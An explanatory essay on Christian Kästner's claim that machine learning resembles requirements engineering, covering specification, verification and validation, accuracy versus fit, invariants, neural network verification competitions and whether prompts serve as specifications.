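# Christian Kästner on machine learning as requirements engineering and the absence of specifications

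## What did Kästner claim, and what do specification, verification and validation mean?

"Machine Learning is Requirements Engineering", a 2020 essay by Christian Kästner, discusses what people can mean when they call a machine-learned program correct or faulty. Kästner teaches and researches software engineering at Carnegie Mellon University. In ordinary programming, developers write the rules that a program follows, whereas in machine learning a training algorithm derives the rules from data. The resulting model is a function that turns inputs into predictions. A model might take a radiology image and predict whether the patient has cancer, or take a recording and predict which words the speaker used.

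### Kästner, the course and the book

Kästner is a professor at CMU's School of Computer Science and heads its PhD programme in software engineering. According to Paderborn University, which interviewed him when he lectured there, his research mainly concerns software analysis and the limits of modularity (building software from separable parts). He came to machine learning through teaching. Many graduates of CMU's master's programme in software engineering went on to build products with machine-learning components, and he wanted colleagues to offer a course on the subject. When nobody did, he taught it himself with his colleague Eunsuk Kang.

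They first taught the course to 12 graduate students in the autumn of 2019, under the name *Software Engineering for AI-Enabled Systems*. The questions on the course page, CMU's *Software Engineering for AI-Enabled Systems* (2019), already included the later essay's problem of how anyone could specify or evaluate the correctness of a system with an AI component. A few months later Kästner (2020), in *Teaching Software Engineering for AI-Enabled Systems*, written with Kang, described machine learning as a tool for problems whose solution developers cannot specify. The course still runs, now as *Machine Learning in Production*. Kästner taught it with Claire Le Goues in spring 2026, and the second lecture on the schedule in CMU's *Machine Learning in Production / AI Engineering* (2026) was titled "Correctness and Risk".

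The essay appeared on Medium with the subtitle "On the Role of Bugs, Verification, and Validation in Machine Learning". It was available by early June 2020, when El-Soufi and Fleischmann (2020) cited it in *Requirements and Risks*, a presentation at TU Darmstadt. Kästner gives the full argument in the "Model Quality" chapter of his textbook, Kästner (2025), *Machine Learning in Production*. He developed the book alongside the course, and MIT Press published it on 8 April 2025. This account follows the book.

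### The claim

Kästner argues that a learned model has no specification, meaning a statement of what it must output for each input, against which somebody could check it. Software engineers call a program correct when it meets its specification and call a departure from the specification a bug, so neither term has a firm meaning for a model. People can instead judge a model's fit, meaning how useful it is for a given problem, taking its mistakes into account. Evaluating a model is therefore validation, which means checking it against what users need, and machine learning is closer to requirements engineering than to coding. Requirements engineering is the work of finding out what is needed, settling conflicts between needs and writing a specification that fits them. A training algorithm derives a model from data much as a requirements engineer derives a specification from interviews. On this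 view, one can treat the trained model as itself a specification. *Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (Alves, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) reports the essay in these terms. *Identifying Concerns When Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Villamizar, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) adds that, as a consequence, the learned behaviour can be wrong even though the programmers implemented the learning algorithm correctly.

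The claim that a model has no specification is compatible with the claim that it is one. The first means that nothing is written down before training to check the model against, and the second describes the model's role once it exists. Both use terms that software engineers had long before machine learning became common, and these terms are easiest to learn from a program that doesn't involve machine learning.

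### A function with a specification

Kästner's example is a small function called `next_date`, which takes a year, a month and a day and returns the next day's date. The specification is a short comment above the code. It defines the permitted ranges (months from 1 to 12, days from 1 to 31), the calendar (Gregorian) and the form of the answer (year, month and day). It also requires the function to report an error when the input is not a real date, such as 31 April. The comment determines the correct output for every possible input, so a reader who knows the Gregorian calendar can work out the answer without looking at the code.

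Checking an implementation against its specification or requirements is verification, and the usual way to do it is testing. A test runs the function on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. In the programming language Python a single check looks like this:

`assert next_date(2020, 2, 28) == (2020, 2, 29)`

If the two sides differ, the check fails, and then either the test itself is wrong or the programmer has found a bug. Kästner gives eight such checks for `next_date`. Four of them show how they probe the places where calendars are awkward:

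| Input | Expected output | What the check probes |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2011 | 1 February 2011 | the end of a month |
| 28 February 2020 | 29 February 2020 | a leap year |
| 28 February 2021 | 1 March 2021 | an ordinary year |
| 28 February 1900 | 1 March 1900 | a century year without a leap day |

A bug is behaviour that departs from the specification, even for a single input. Suppose a programmer remembers that years divisible by four are leap years, except for century years, but forgets that century years divisible by 400, such as 2000, are also leap years. The resulting function passes all eight checks, but it skips from 28 February 2000 to 1 March and rejects 29 February 2000 as invalid. The function has a bug even though it correctly handles all but two of the 146,097 days in the Gregorian calendar's 400-year cycle, or more than 99.99 percent of them.

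Kästner points out that nobody is satisfied with a function that finds the next day "correctly for 99 percent of all provided dates in practice", and that engineers tolerate approximations and occasional errors only where the specification explicitly allows them. A team may decide not to fix a bug because the repair costs too much or would break something else, but the function is still incorrect and users must cope with the bug.

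The same example shows the limit of testing. The eight checks raise confidence, but they cover only eight dates, and the missing leap day is not among them. Programmers can do better by measuring coverage, the portion of the code that the tests run. Kästner's coverage report for `next_date` shows that no test has exercised the 400-year rule. Even when testing finds bugs, it cannot show that none remain.

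### When the specification is the mistake

Suppose the programmer fixes the leap-year rule, and it then turns out that the customer needed the next date in the Hebrew calendar. The function passes every test and meets its specification exactly, but it is of no use to the customer.

Verification cannot reveal this mistake, because it takes the specification as given. Validation would have revealed it, since that means checking whether a specification or an implementation meets the users' actual needs. Developers can do this by, for instance, showing prototypes to users or collecting reactions from early use. In the usual formula, verification means checking whether the team built the system right, and validation means checking whether it built the right system. The Hebrew-calendar customer's function passes verification but fails validation, so it would be wrong to call the problem a bug in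 the code.

The customer's need was a requirement, which is something that users, the law or the surroundings need a system to achieve in the world. A specification covers only inputs and outputs. Kästner illustrates the difference with a smartwatch that detects falls. The requirement is that emergency responders get a call when the wearer has fallen. Software can detect falls only through sensor readings, so part of the specification is that the controller must output "call emergency responder" 30 seconds after the input "fall detected", unless the wearer has pressed a button to say that all is well. Meeting the specification fulfils the requirement only under certain assumptions, for example that the sensors track the movement of the wrist and that somebody responds to the call.

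Kästner writes the relation in two lines of logic, in which the symbol ⊨ means that whatever stands on its left guarantees what stands on its right:

- ASM ∧ SPEC ⊨ REQ: the assumptions and the specification together guarantee the requirement.
- IMPL ⊨ SPEC: the implementation guarantees the specification.

A controller that waits 120 seconds when the specification requires 30 has a bug, because it violates the second line. If the specification omits the cancel button, the second line can hold even though the watch calls ambulances for people who are fine.

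The first line can also fail in a way that reading the code would not reveal. In 1993 Lufthansa Flight 2904 overran the runway in Warsaw. The aircraft's software had to keep the thrust reversers, which help a plane brake, from engaging in the air. It could not directly detect whether the plane was in the air, so it relied on sensors and released the reversers only if each landing gear carried at least 6.3 tons or the wheels turned faster than 72 knots. The designers had assumed that a plane on the ground would always meet one of these conditions. In heavy rain and wind, the wheels aquaplaned and one landing gear carried too little weight, so the software blocked the reversers for several seconds after touchdown, exactly as specified. Kästner considers false assumptions of this kind a more pressing problem than coding mistakes in almost every discussion of safety, although engineers focus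 mostly on the coding mistakes.

### What engineers get from a specification

Even though a perfect match with the specification can still end in a crash, engineers value specifications, mainly because they make it possible to divide the work. Kästner's example is a function in tax software, `compute_deductions`, which takes a customer's adjusted gross income and expenses and returns the deductions. Its specification is a few lines long and refers to the relevant part of the US tax code for the details. One developer can write the function from those lines without understanding the rest of the program. Another, who works on the tax return, can use the function before it is finished and without seeing how it works. Testers can examine it alone. If the final tax return contains an error, the specification helps to determine which part is at fault. The same holds for components that a team buys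 from outside and whose code it cannot see.

Kästner acknowledges that comprehensive and formal specifications are rare, and that engineers routinely work from vague or incomplete descriptions and make up for them by talking to each other and testing a great deal. `next_date` is therefore closer to an ideal than to typical practice. The ideal gives "correct" a meaning. Even with a sloppy description of a tax function, two developers who disagree about an output can usually check the law to see who is right.

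The most demanding use of a specification is formal verification, a mathematical proof that an implementation matches its specification. A proof about `next_date` would cover every date at once. Eight tests missed the forgotten 400-year rule, but attempting a proof would reveal the bug because the proof could not be completed. Kästner calls formal verification the strongest form of assurance. He also says in the book that it is expensive, depends on experts and cannot be fully automated, so it is used mainly for a few critical pieces of software, such as operating systems and spacecraft control programs.

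A proof establishes the second of the two lines of logic, IMPL ⊨ SPEC, but assumes that the specification is the right one. This assumption matters more for Kästner's argument than the effort a proof takes. A Gregorian `next_date` is useless to the Hebrew-calendar customer whether it has been tested or proven to meet its specification. A proof that the Lufthansa software matched its specification would not have helped the plane to brake. Even if proofs became easy enough to produce for every program, each program would still need a specification.

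### A function without one

Kästner compares `compute_deductions` with a second function, `transcribe`, from an imaginary start-up that sells automatic transcripts to academic researchers. The function takes an audio file and, according to the comment above it, returns the text spoken in the file. Its purpose is clear, and on the page it looks just like `next_date`, with a name, an input and a one-sentence description.

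The two comments differ when used as specifications. The comment on `next_date` leads to one answer for 28 February 1900, but the comment on `transcribe` does not settle whether the transcript of an interview should keep a speaker's false starts, or what should appear where two people talk at once or a cough covers half a word. Some outputs would be plainly wrong, such as "good evening" for a clear "good morning", but the comment gives no general way to tell whether the transcript of any given recording is correct.

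Kästner adds that it does not even determine when the output is good enough, because that depends on how the surrounding system uses the output. A researcher looking for themes in forty interviews can tolerate an occasional garbled word. But one of the start-up's customers complains about medical diagnoses that the model got wrong with high confidence, and a single wrong word may matter to that customer.

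## Why does Kästner say that a learned model cannot be correct or buggy?

Whenever somebody calls a program correct, Kästner asks what it is correct with regard to. For `next_date`, the answer is the comment above the code. His main example of a learned model is `hasCancer`, a function that takes a radiology image and details such as the patient's age and returns true or false. A physician makes the final diagnosis. The function's comment describes the task as determining whether the image shows signs of cancer, but no document specifies which images do.

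Specialists in proving things about programs are careful about the same point. According to *10 Misconceptions about Formal Methods*, they verify that code conforms to a specification and let the client decide what counts as correct.

### Why nobody has written the rules down

Kästner holds that developers turn to machine learning because they cannot write a specification. Either the problem is too complex or nobody knows the rules. He takes a list of suitable problems from the engineer Geoff Hulten. Some are intrinsically hard, such as recognising speech, which people do without fully understanding how. For others, such as recommending music, somebody could write rules, but there would be too many to maintain, or they would go out of date too quickly. Kästner advises against machine learning where developers can state the right behaviour precisely and errors are unacceptable, as in accounting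 or in sending control signals in an aircraft.

This premise is strongest for perception. For music, the lack of rules is partly a matter of cost. Some learned models have something close to a specification. For example, a team may train a small model to reproduce the answers of a large one that costs too much to run, and the large model then supplies an expected output for any input. Kästner's claim describes the typical use of machine learning better than every function that a computer could learn from data.

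Developers have goals, intuitions and examples instead of rules. An example pairs an input with its expected output, such as a particular scan with the answer "cancer". Kästner allows that one could see such pairs as partial specifications, which constrain some of a model's behaviour without determining the right output for every input. But the hospital wants answers about scans that are not among the examples. Kästner's smartwatch example has the same problem. He expects the model to report a fall if the sensor readings are similar to those in the training data, but nobody has defined "similar". A wearer who drops heavily into an armchair might produce readings that resemble both recorded falls and recorded non-falls.

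### Why one wrong prediction does not condemn a model

Kästner writes two tests for the cancer model, like ordinary software tests. One asserts that the first patient's scan shows cancer, the other that the second patient's does not. A team would expect tax software to pass every such test, but nobody would reject a cancer model because it got the second patient wrong. A model that is right on 90 percent of its test data might be pretty good. The team would want to know how often the model errs and on which patients.

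Kästner rejects randomness as the explanation for this tolerance. Most trained models are deterministic, so they always give the same answer for the same scan. Models that generate text or images often include a random choice, but developers can usually switch it off. When engineers measure how long a program takes to run, the results vary, and repeating the measurement brings them closer to the true figure. Running the cancer model a thousand times on one scan would only repeat the same answer, which would not help determine whether the patient has cancer.

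A model's mistakes also don't fall randomly across inputs. Engineers can estimate how likely a train's steel axle is to break, and one axle usually breaks independently of the others. But an obstacle detector for a driverless train might be right 99.99 percent of the time and still consistently miss people in wheelchairs. That average would badly understate the risk to them.

### Fit instead of correctness

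Kästner therefore asks whether a model is good enough for a particular use despite its mistakes. He takes the idea from the statistician George Box, who wrote of scientific models in general that "all models are wrong, but some models are useful". Newton's laws of motion give wrong answers at very high speeds and very small scales, yet engineers rely on them for everyday objects. Kästner suggests that people might similarly trust a cancer model more if they knew when not to use it, for instance on children.

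The parallel with Newton's laws is limited because physicists have better theories that show where those laws are inaccurate. A hospital rarely has a better theory to check its cancer model against, and may learn where the model is inaccurate only by seeing it fail.

Kästner also quotes Box's advice that scientists should look for what is "importantly wrong", because it is inappropriate to worry about mice "when there are tigers abroad". A count of errors gives mice and tigers the same weight. Wu and Kästner (2024), in *Model Correctness and Accuracy*, the slides for a lecture in the CMU course, give results that show the problem. A model has sorted 164 cases into grade 5 cancer, the less aggressive grade 3, and benign:

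| | Actually grade 5 | Actually grade 3 | Actually benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicts grade 5 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Model predicts grade 3 | 3 | 24 | 10 |
| Model predicts benign | 5 | 22 | 82 |
| Total | 18 | 52 | 94 |

The 116 correct predictions (10 + 24 + 82) lie on the diagonal. Prediction accuracy is the share of predictions on labelled test data that match the expected answers, which here is 116 out of 164, or 70.7 percent. The first column is more alarming because the model classified five of the 18 grade 5 cancers, or 28 percent, as benign. It also classified 22 grade 3 cancers as benign, so about one in four of its 109 benign predictions was for a patient with cancer.

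A much safer model could have the same accuracy of 70.7 percent. If a second model differed only in that it classified those five cancers as grade 3, it would still be wrong about all five, but five seriously ill patients would at least have learned that they had cancer.

Accuracy also depends on the question being asked. Kästner notes that one can reduce such a table to a single class. If the question is only whether a case is grade 5, the same model is right 148 times out of 164, or 90.2 percent. This higher score is only slightly above the 89.0 percent that a program would get by never reporting grade 5.

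Kästner considers a missed cancer much worse than a false alarm, because a missed cancer may be treated too late, whereas a false alarm leads to stress and further procedures. How much harm the five misses would do depends on how the hospital uses the model. If radiologists examine every scan and use the model only to decide which to read first, they will still see all five. If the hospital sends patients home based on the model's answer, those five will go untreated. The table is the same in both cases, so readers cannot tell from it alone whether the model fits the hospital's use. The table also includes only 18 grade 5 patients, so one more miss would raise the miss rate from 28 to 33 percent.

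### Why learning resembles requirements engineering

Kästner explains the difference between programs and models through two kinds of reasoning. Deductive reasoning goes from general rules to particular cases, as when a programmer works out from the rules of the calendar what `next_date` must return. Inductive reasoning goes from particular observations to a general rule, as when scientists look for laws of nature. The observations may strongly suggest a rule, but they cannot guarantee that the next case will follow it. Machine learning is inductive, and Kästner says this is why a firm notion of correctness is so hard to find.

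Ordinary software development also has an inductive stage. Before coding begins, requirements engineers generalise from what they learn to a specification. In Kästner's comparison, data correspond to the engineers' interviews, training to their synthesis, and the model to the specification. Coding corresponds to packaging the model as an inference service, a program that receives inputs and returns the model's predictions. This is usually straightforward because tools generate the code. Wu and Kästner's slides present the comparison under the heading "My pet theory".

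In the logic from the smartwatch example, if the model is the specification, then IMPL ⊨ SPEC requires only that the service return what the model computes. Almost all the difficulty is then in ASM ∧ SPEC ⊨ REQ, that is, in whether a system that behaves like this model would achieve what people need where they use it.

Bugs in the usual sense can still occur in the code that packages a model as a service. Kästner warns that the service must prepare its inputs exactly as the training code did. If it supplies an image's colours in a different order, the predictions may be worthless, and an engineer can trace the fault to the mismatch between the service and the training code. The libraries that train models can also contain such bugs, since they have specifications and their developers test them much like other software.

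Problems with the data look more like mistakes in requirements engineering. Kästner imagines that the fall detector's training data came from one network of senior homes. Customers elsewhere may have plush carpets, on which a fall produces a different acceleration pattern. Even if the code were flawless, the developers would have learned from too narrow a group, like a requirements engineer who interviewed only some of the future users.

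Kästner concedes that models differ from written specifications in an important way, because most models are not easy to interpret and people often find it hard to judge whether they fit a problem. He thinks this arguably makes a model harder to validate. A caregiver can read a written rule that the watch waits 30 seconds before calling for help and object that 30 seconds is too long.

Beyond the difference he concedes, machine learning and requirements engineering also differ in how they handle conflicting needs. A requirements engineer has to resolve the conflict when users want incompatible things, and can record the reasons. If the physicians who label training scans disagree, a training algorithm finds the model that best matches the labels it receives, and nobody need decide whose judgement should prevail. Training therefore does the generalising part of requirements engineering, but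 people still have to negotiate, for example by choosing who labels the scans and how heavily to penalise a missed cancer.

### Which words to use

Kästner recommends avoiding the term "model bug" and not discussing whether a model is correct, because "bug" and "correct" bring expectations from software testing. He prefers "fit" and "accuracy". In his book he also avoids "performance", which usually means accuracy to data scientists and speed to software engineers. In the slides he is less strict about that word, but he advises care in calling accuracy measurement "testing", since that also suggests correctness. Wu and Kästner write that the comparison with verification and validation may help people to think but will probably confuse them without a longer explanation.

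### Objection: a label makes each prediction right or wrong

If a model predicts that a growth is benign and a biopsy finds cancer, the model was wrong. Calculating accuracy requires such judgments, and Kästner himself speaks of wrong predictions throughout. An error in ordinary software is still a bug even when people tolerate it, so it seems inconsistent not to call the five missed grade 5 cancers bugs too.

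A view of specifications that predates the rise of machine learning strengthens this objection. In *Specifications are necessarily informal*, Le Charlier and Flener (1998) argue that the correctness of a useful program corresponds to an objective fact that can be stated simply, precisely and understandably. "The function returns true exactly when the patient has cancer" looks like such a statement.

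Kästner argues that labels exist only for the test data, and accuracy on those data does not directly measure accuracy on other inputs. The slides add that there is often no reliable ground truth, because the labels rest on human judgement and people disagree. This second argument is good for tasks such as summarising emails, where many different outputs are acceptable, but weaker for detecting cancer, where a biopsy can often show whether the patient has it.

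His distinction between requirements and specifications gives a better answer, though he does not use it for this purpose. Whether the patient has cancer is a fact about the world, but the function receives only an image and a few details. Two patients might have indistinguishable scans and records even though only one has a tumour, which is too small to show. A function that gives one answer per input must then be wrong about one of them, so the sentence about having cancer is a requirement and cannot serve as the function's specification. A specification would have to fix the output for that scan, and the right choice would depend on how bad a missed cancer is compared with a false alarm.

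The objection is therefore right about individual predictions, but it does not provide the missing specification. Whether to call the five misses bugs is partly a choice of words. If people called them bugs, practically every useful model would count as buggy, and the word would no longer distinguish good models from bad ones.

### Objection: a team can verify an agreed accuracy

Suppose a hospital's contract requires a model to be right about at least 95 percent of a set of test scans. Anyone with the scans and their labels can check this, and Kästner's own definition of verification includes checking against a requirement. He also encourages such agreements. His checklist for machine-learning components starts with setting a minimum accuracy where possible, and he would like teams to document, as a contract, the qualities they have negotiated, though he says they rarely do.

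Kästner replies that somebody must first decide how accurate the model needs to be for its intended use, and that this decision is a matter of validation. An accuracy of 99 percent may be exceptionally good for cancer prognosis and terrible for avoiding aircraft collisions. In drug discovery even 10 percent may be enough, because researchers are willing to look through many false leads. A badly chosen number can be worse than none. In another example from the slides, five of 10,000 people have cancer. A program that always answers "no cancer" is right 9,995 times and would easily satisfy a contract requiring 95 percent accuracy, although it finds none of the five. A program that guesses at random finds three of them but is right only half the time.

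The hospital could write a better contract, for example one that sets a minimum share of grade 5 cancers to detect and a maximum share of false alarms. Each clause could be verified, so Kästner's heading "Model Validation, not Model Verification" is too sweeping if it is meant to rule this out. But such a contract is still a partial specification. Two models could both satisfy it and give opposite answers about the same patient, and the contract would not determine which was wrong.

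### Objection: ordinary software lacks full specifications too

Software engineers made this point long before machine learning became common. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis gave the complexity of specifying many real programs as one reason why formal verification is hard to justify. Kästner grants the point and suggests only that machine learning may take engineers further in a direction they were already going. The slides make a stronger claim, that engineers rarely assure correctness and often judge ordinary software by its fitness for purpose. The next slide refers students to Mary Shaw's *Myths and Mythconceptions* (2021), an essay on programming languages whose keywords include "sufficient correctness" and "fitness to task". If engineers judge all software by its fitness for purpose, it is not obvious how models differ from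 other software.

The best reply available to Kästner is a remark in another version of *Model Correctness and Accuracy* that even informal and incomplete specifications let people analyse whether outputs correspond to inputs. Developers who disagree about a tax deduction can consult the law, but two radiologists who disagree about a scan have no comparable text. Informality alone therefore does not prevent people from judging correctness, which agrees with Le Charlier and Flener's view that a specification can be both informal and precise.

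This reply works for tax software, but it does not separate learned programs from handwritten ones. Kästner mentions a simple handwritten rule that could serve as a baseline for a cancer model: predict cancer if the image has more than ten dark pixels surrounded by lighter ones. A tester can verify that the code counts the pixels properly, but how well the rule finds cancer is a question of fit, as it is for a learned model. Both programs lack a specification of the task, and machine learning is not the reason. The handwritten program does at least have a readable rule that somebody can check the code against, whereas people usually have to judge a learned model's fit without one.

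## What can be tested or proved without a full specification?

A team can write down a lot about how a cancer model should behave, even though nobody can write down the right answer for every scan. For example, it can name the patients for whom a mistake would be worst, or the parts of an image that should not affect the prediction. In the second half of *Model Quality*, Kästner describes how engineers can test a model against such partial specifications, and he pairs most of the methods with a counterpart from ordinary software testing.

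### Accuracy on slices of the data

A model's overall accuracy can hide its failures on a particular group, such as the people in wheelchairs whom the train's obstacle detector missed. To find such failures, engineers measure accuracy separately on slices, which are deliberately chosen subsets of the test data. Kästner suggests slicing the cancer data by cancer type and severity, patient age and gender, and the scanner used.

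The hard part is choosing the slices. Teams often slice by whatever the data record, but Kästner wants them to start from what the system has to achieve. Users of a voice assistant may forgive it for misunderstanding "Add asafetida to my shopping list" but not "Call mom", so simple calling commands should have their own slice. Testers of ordinary software also divide inputs into groups and try some from each. For `next_date`, they can use the specification to identify groups such as leap years, months with 30 days, and the last day of a month. No document lists the groups for radiology images, so a team may learn that its model does badly on teenage girls only when a radiologist notices.

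Slices also get small quickly. The lecture table in the previous section included 18 patients with grade 5 cancer. Splitting them by gender and into three age groups would leave an average of three patients per slice, too few to measure anything reliably.

### Tests of a single behaviour

A model can score well for the wrong reason. Kästner retells a case in which each scan included the scanner's identification number, and some models for detecting cancer learned to use that number. Hospitals use mobile scanners for patients too sick to move, so scans from those machines were more likely to show cancer. A shortcut like this raises accuracy on test data from the same source but may not work elsewhere.

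Engineers use behavioural tests to look for shortcuts and missing abilities in a model. They build the data for each test around one thing the model should have learned. Kästner's main example is sentiment analysis, in which a model decides whether a text expresses a favourable opinion. He takes a list of expected behaviours from Ribeiro and colleagues' paper on CheckList, a method for testing language models. For instance, the model should understand negation, cope with typing errors, and give the author's opinion more weight than other people's.

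To test how a sentiment model handles negation, an engineer can write a template such as "I [negation] [positive verb] the [thing]" and have a program fill the gaps. The model should rate all the resulting sentences, such as "I didn't enjoy the flight" and "I never liked the food", as negative. If it gets a third of them wrong, it handles negation badly, even if these errors barely lower its overall accuracy because negated sentences are rare in real reviews.

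The engineer has specified the correct output for each of these sentences in advance, much as the comment on `next_date` does for dates. But nobody can list all the behaviours that a good model needs, and Kästner acknowledges that this brings back the problem of the missing specification. In practice, developers often study wrong predictions, guess what the model has failed to learn, and write tests for that. They can also train the model on data like the test sentences, which typically improves it. They then need to test it on sentences built differently, because a good result on the old template might show only that the model has learned the template.

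### Invariants

Slices and behavioural tests usually require labels, which are expensive. An invariant usually relates the model's outputs for two inputs, so engineers can test it without knowing the right answer for either. Kästner gives the general form as

h(f(x)) = f(g(x)) for every input x,

where f is the model, g is a change to the input, and h is the change that the output should undergo as a result. Two of his examples work like this, with illustrative outputs added:

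| | Cropping a scan | Negating a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Input x | a radiology image | "The service is good" |
| g, the change to the input | trim the edges slightly | replace "is" with "is not" |
| h, the change to the output | none | subtract the score from 1 |
| Model's output f(x) | cancer | 0.9 (very favourable) |
| Required output for g(x) | cancer | 0.1 |
| Example of a violation | no cancer | 0.7 |

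The cropping test could expose a model that relies on a scanner number in the corner of the image. Other invariants use an inequality. If two customers differ only in income, a model that sets credit limits should never give the higher earner a lower limit.

Invariants constrain a model only loosely. A program that answers "no cancer" to every scan satisfies the cropping invariant. One that gives every sentence a score of 0.5 satisfies the negation invariant, because 1 − 0.5 is also 0.5. A team therefore still needs labelled data to find out whether the model is useful.

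### Why engineers count violations as a rate

Programmers use invariants for ordinary software too. One for `next_date` is that the day in the output must be either 1 or one more than the day in the input. Kästner would not accept a function that violated this for even 0.001 percent of random inputs, since every violation is a bug. (The reverse does not hold. The version with the forgotten 400-year rule goes from 28 February 2000 to 1 March, which is wrong but satisfies the invariant.)

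Engineers usually measure how often a model violates the invariant over a sample of inputs and treat the result as another kind of accuracy. One reason is that many of these invariants are only roughly true. Cropping might remove a tumour at the edge of a scan, which should change the prediction. "The film is not perfect" could come from a favourable review. Even where the invariant is right, a team that tolerates some wrong predictions has little reason to reject a model over one violation.

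The rate of violations depends heavily on the sample. Scans from daily use show how often violations would affect real patients, whereas randomly generated images look like white noise and reveal little about patients. Engineers can also search for inputs that violate the invariant. This helps with debugging, but Kästner warns that the number of violations found per hour may reflect the quality of the search more than the quality of the model.

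Kästner says that most invariants for models are not strict, but some are. Suppose a lender's rules forbid any use of gender, and swapping the gender on one application changes the decision. The lender has broken its rule, even if every other application passes. The model has violated a written requirement on a single input, which is what a bug is in ordinary software. Kästner's advice to avoid the word "bug" is therefore less convincing where a partial specification is strict.

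### What a proof can establish

Formal verification can show that an invariant holds for every possible input. Kästner's simplest example is a decision tree for credit scoring, a model that reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. If no question in the tree refers to age, the model cannot use age directly. But it may still use the length of a customer's credit history, which tends to increase with age. Older and younger customers might therefore get very different scores even though the proof is sound.

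Neural networks are harder to verify because their calculations are not laid out as readable questions. Researchers compare verification tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. In a typical task, a tool receives a network, an image and a limit on how much each pixel may change, and must determine whether any permitted change would alter the label. The leading tools calculate bounds on the network's outputs for the whole set of permitted images. If the bounds show that the right label always scores highest, the tool has proved that no permitted change alters the label. If the bounds are too loose to show this, the tool splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again. Tools also search for a counterexample, a permitted image that the network gets wrong.

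Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported 8 teams and 25 sets of tasks. A year later there were 11 teams and 30 sets, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Some of its results show the range:

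| Network | Parameters (learned numbers) | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for aircraft (45 networks) | 13,000 each | ten rules about which turn to advise | 139 proofs, 47 counterexamples |
| Image classifier VGGNet-16 | 138 million | same label after changes to between one pixel and all pixels | 18 proofs |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | same label after tiny changes to all pixels | 123 proofs, 77 unsettled |
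| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | same label after changes to all pixels | 36 counterexamples, 9 unsettled |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGGNet-16, but their design is harder to analyse, and the organisers of that set had removed the easy tasks. None of the networks that Ladner and colleagues describe is a large language model. The closest set uses a language model to turn sentences into lists of numbers, but the tools verify only a 4,000-parameter classifier that takes those numbers as input.

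The tools can also be wrong. The organisers recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported results for the fourth-placed tool and one for the winner. Because the organisers often don't know the right answer in advance, a false proof may go unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. In the long run, they want tools to supply proofs that others can check.

Each sound proof about an image covers only that image and its close neighbours, so the result across many images is still a rate. One network classified 83.54 percent of 10,000 test photographs correctly. For 66.04 percent, α,β-CROWN proved that the network would still give the right label if every pixel changed by up to two of the 255 steps of brightness. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of eight steps, classified only 57.19 percent correctly. Somebody has to decide how much accuracy to give up for stability,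 and that depends on what the users need.

Somebody also has to decide which changes matter. A guarantee about two steps of brightness does not cover a tilted camera. One set of tasks in the competition uses a second network to produce slanted versions of handwritten digits, and the tools must show that the classifier labels all of them correctly. The winner proved this for 64 of the 72 tasks and found counterexamples for the other eight. But the second network is also learned, and no specification defines which slanted digits it should produce, so checking whether its images resemble real handwriting is again a matter of validation.

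Proofs may become much easier to produce. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with an AI coding agent, and it settled 3,108 tasks. Even with easier proofs, a hospital would still have to determine which properties its patients need.

### When the evidence is wrong

If a team has to rely on measurements of fit, mistakes in those measurements become serious. Kästner gives an example from *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (2022), which he wrote with Chenyang Yang, Rachel Brower-Sinning and Grace Lewis. A short program generates 200 rows of data, each with 10,000 random numbers and one of two labels chosen at random. There is nothing to learn, so a model should be right about half the time, but the program reports an accuracy of 0.76.

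The program mistakenly picks the 25 columns that best match the labels across all 200 rows before it splits the rows into training and test data. Among 10,000 random columns, some will match the labels by chance, including the labels of the rows later used for testing. The model therefore benefits from information about the test data. Splitting the data before choosing the columns would prevent this.

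Letting test data influence training is a bug in the ordinary sense, unlike a wrong prediction, because the rule against it is clear and an engineer can find the line of code that breaks it. Other leaks are harder to see. If a hospital has several scans of each patient and splits them at random between training and test data, the model may match a test scan to a patient in the training data and reproduce that patient's cancer diagnosis. Developers can also make a test set less reliable by repeatedly testing versions of a model on it and keeping whichever scores best.

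### How much testing is enough

Programmers can measure how much of their code the tests run, but Kästner finds no established equivalent for models. Researchers have proposed counting how many of a network's artificial neurons the test data activate, but he sees no evidence that activating more of them makes a test better in practice. Teams use rules of thumb instead. Geoff Hulten, for example, suggests hundreds of examples for a quick check and thousands for real confidence. But even thousands of examples can't show how a model handles a rare cancer that appears in none of them. People therefore have no agreed standard for judging whether a company tested a model enough before releasing it.

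Security certification has a similar gap. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard, laboratories check IT products against written requirements. These evaluations depend on lists, as Patel (2026) explains in *SoK*, a study of how they fail. If a vendor claims that a device supports twelve encryption options, the evaluator tries each one and may find that only nine work. A learned model has no such list, its version changes whenever its parameters do, and people discover its typical failures instead of specifying them beforehand. Patel concludes that it is unclear what a security requirement for a classifier should state, or what test a laboratory should prescribe for it.

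Patel has worked as an evaluator, but bases this part of the study on published material and the structure of the standard. Patel's conclusion is also slightly too pessimistic if it concerns only what somebody could write down. Someone could write a requirement for proven stability under small changes for a given share of test images, and a laboratory could check it with the competition's tools. It is harder to justify the share, the images and the size of the changes for a particular product.

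### Whether a prompt is a specification

Developers who build on large language models write prompts in ordinary language, some of them thousands of words long. These prompts can omit requirements, even though they may seem to be the specification that Kästner says is missing. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which Kästner co-wrote, tests what happens when prompts leave requirements out. In one example, the prompt for a travel adviser sets a friendly tone and rules out bookings but does not specify whether to warn travellers about visas.

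The researchers collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They wrote prompts that each stated ten of a task's 20 requirements, then checked the outputs against all 20, using either a short program or a language model as the judge. The judge agreed with human checkers 95.6 percent of the time.

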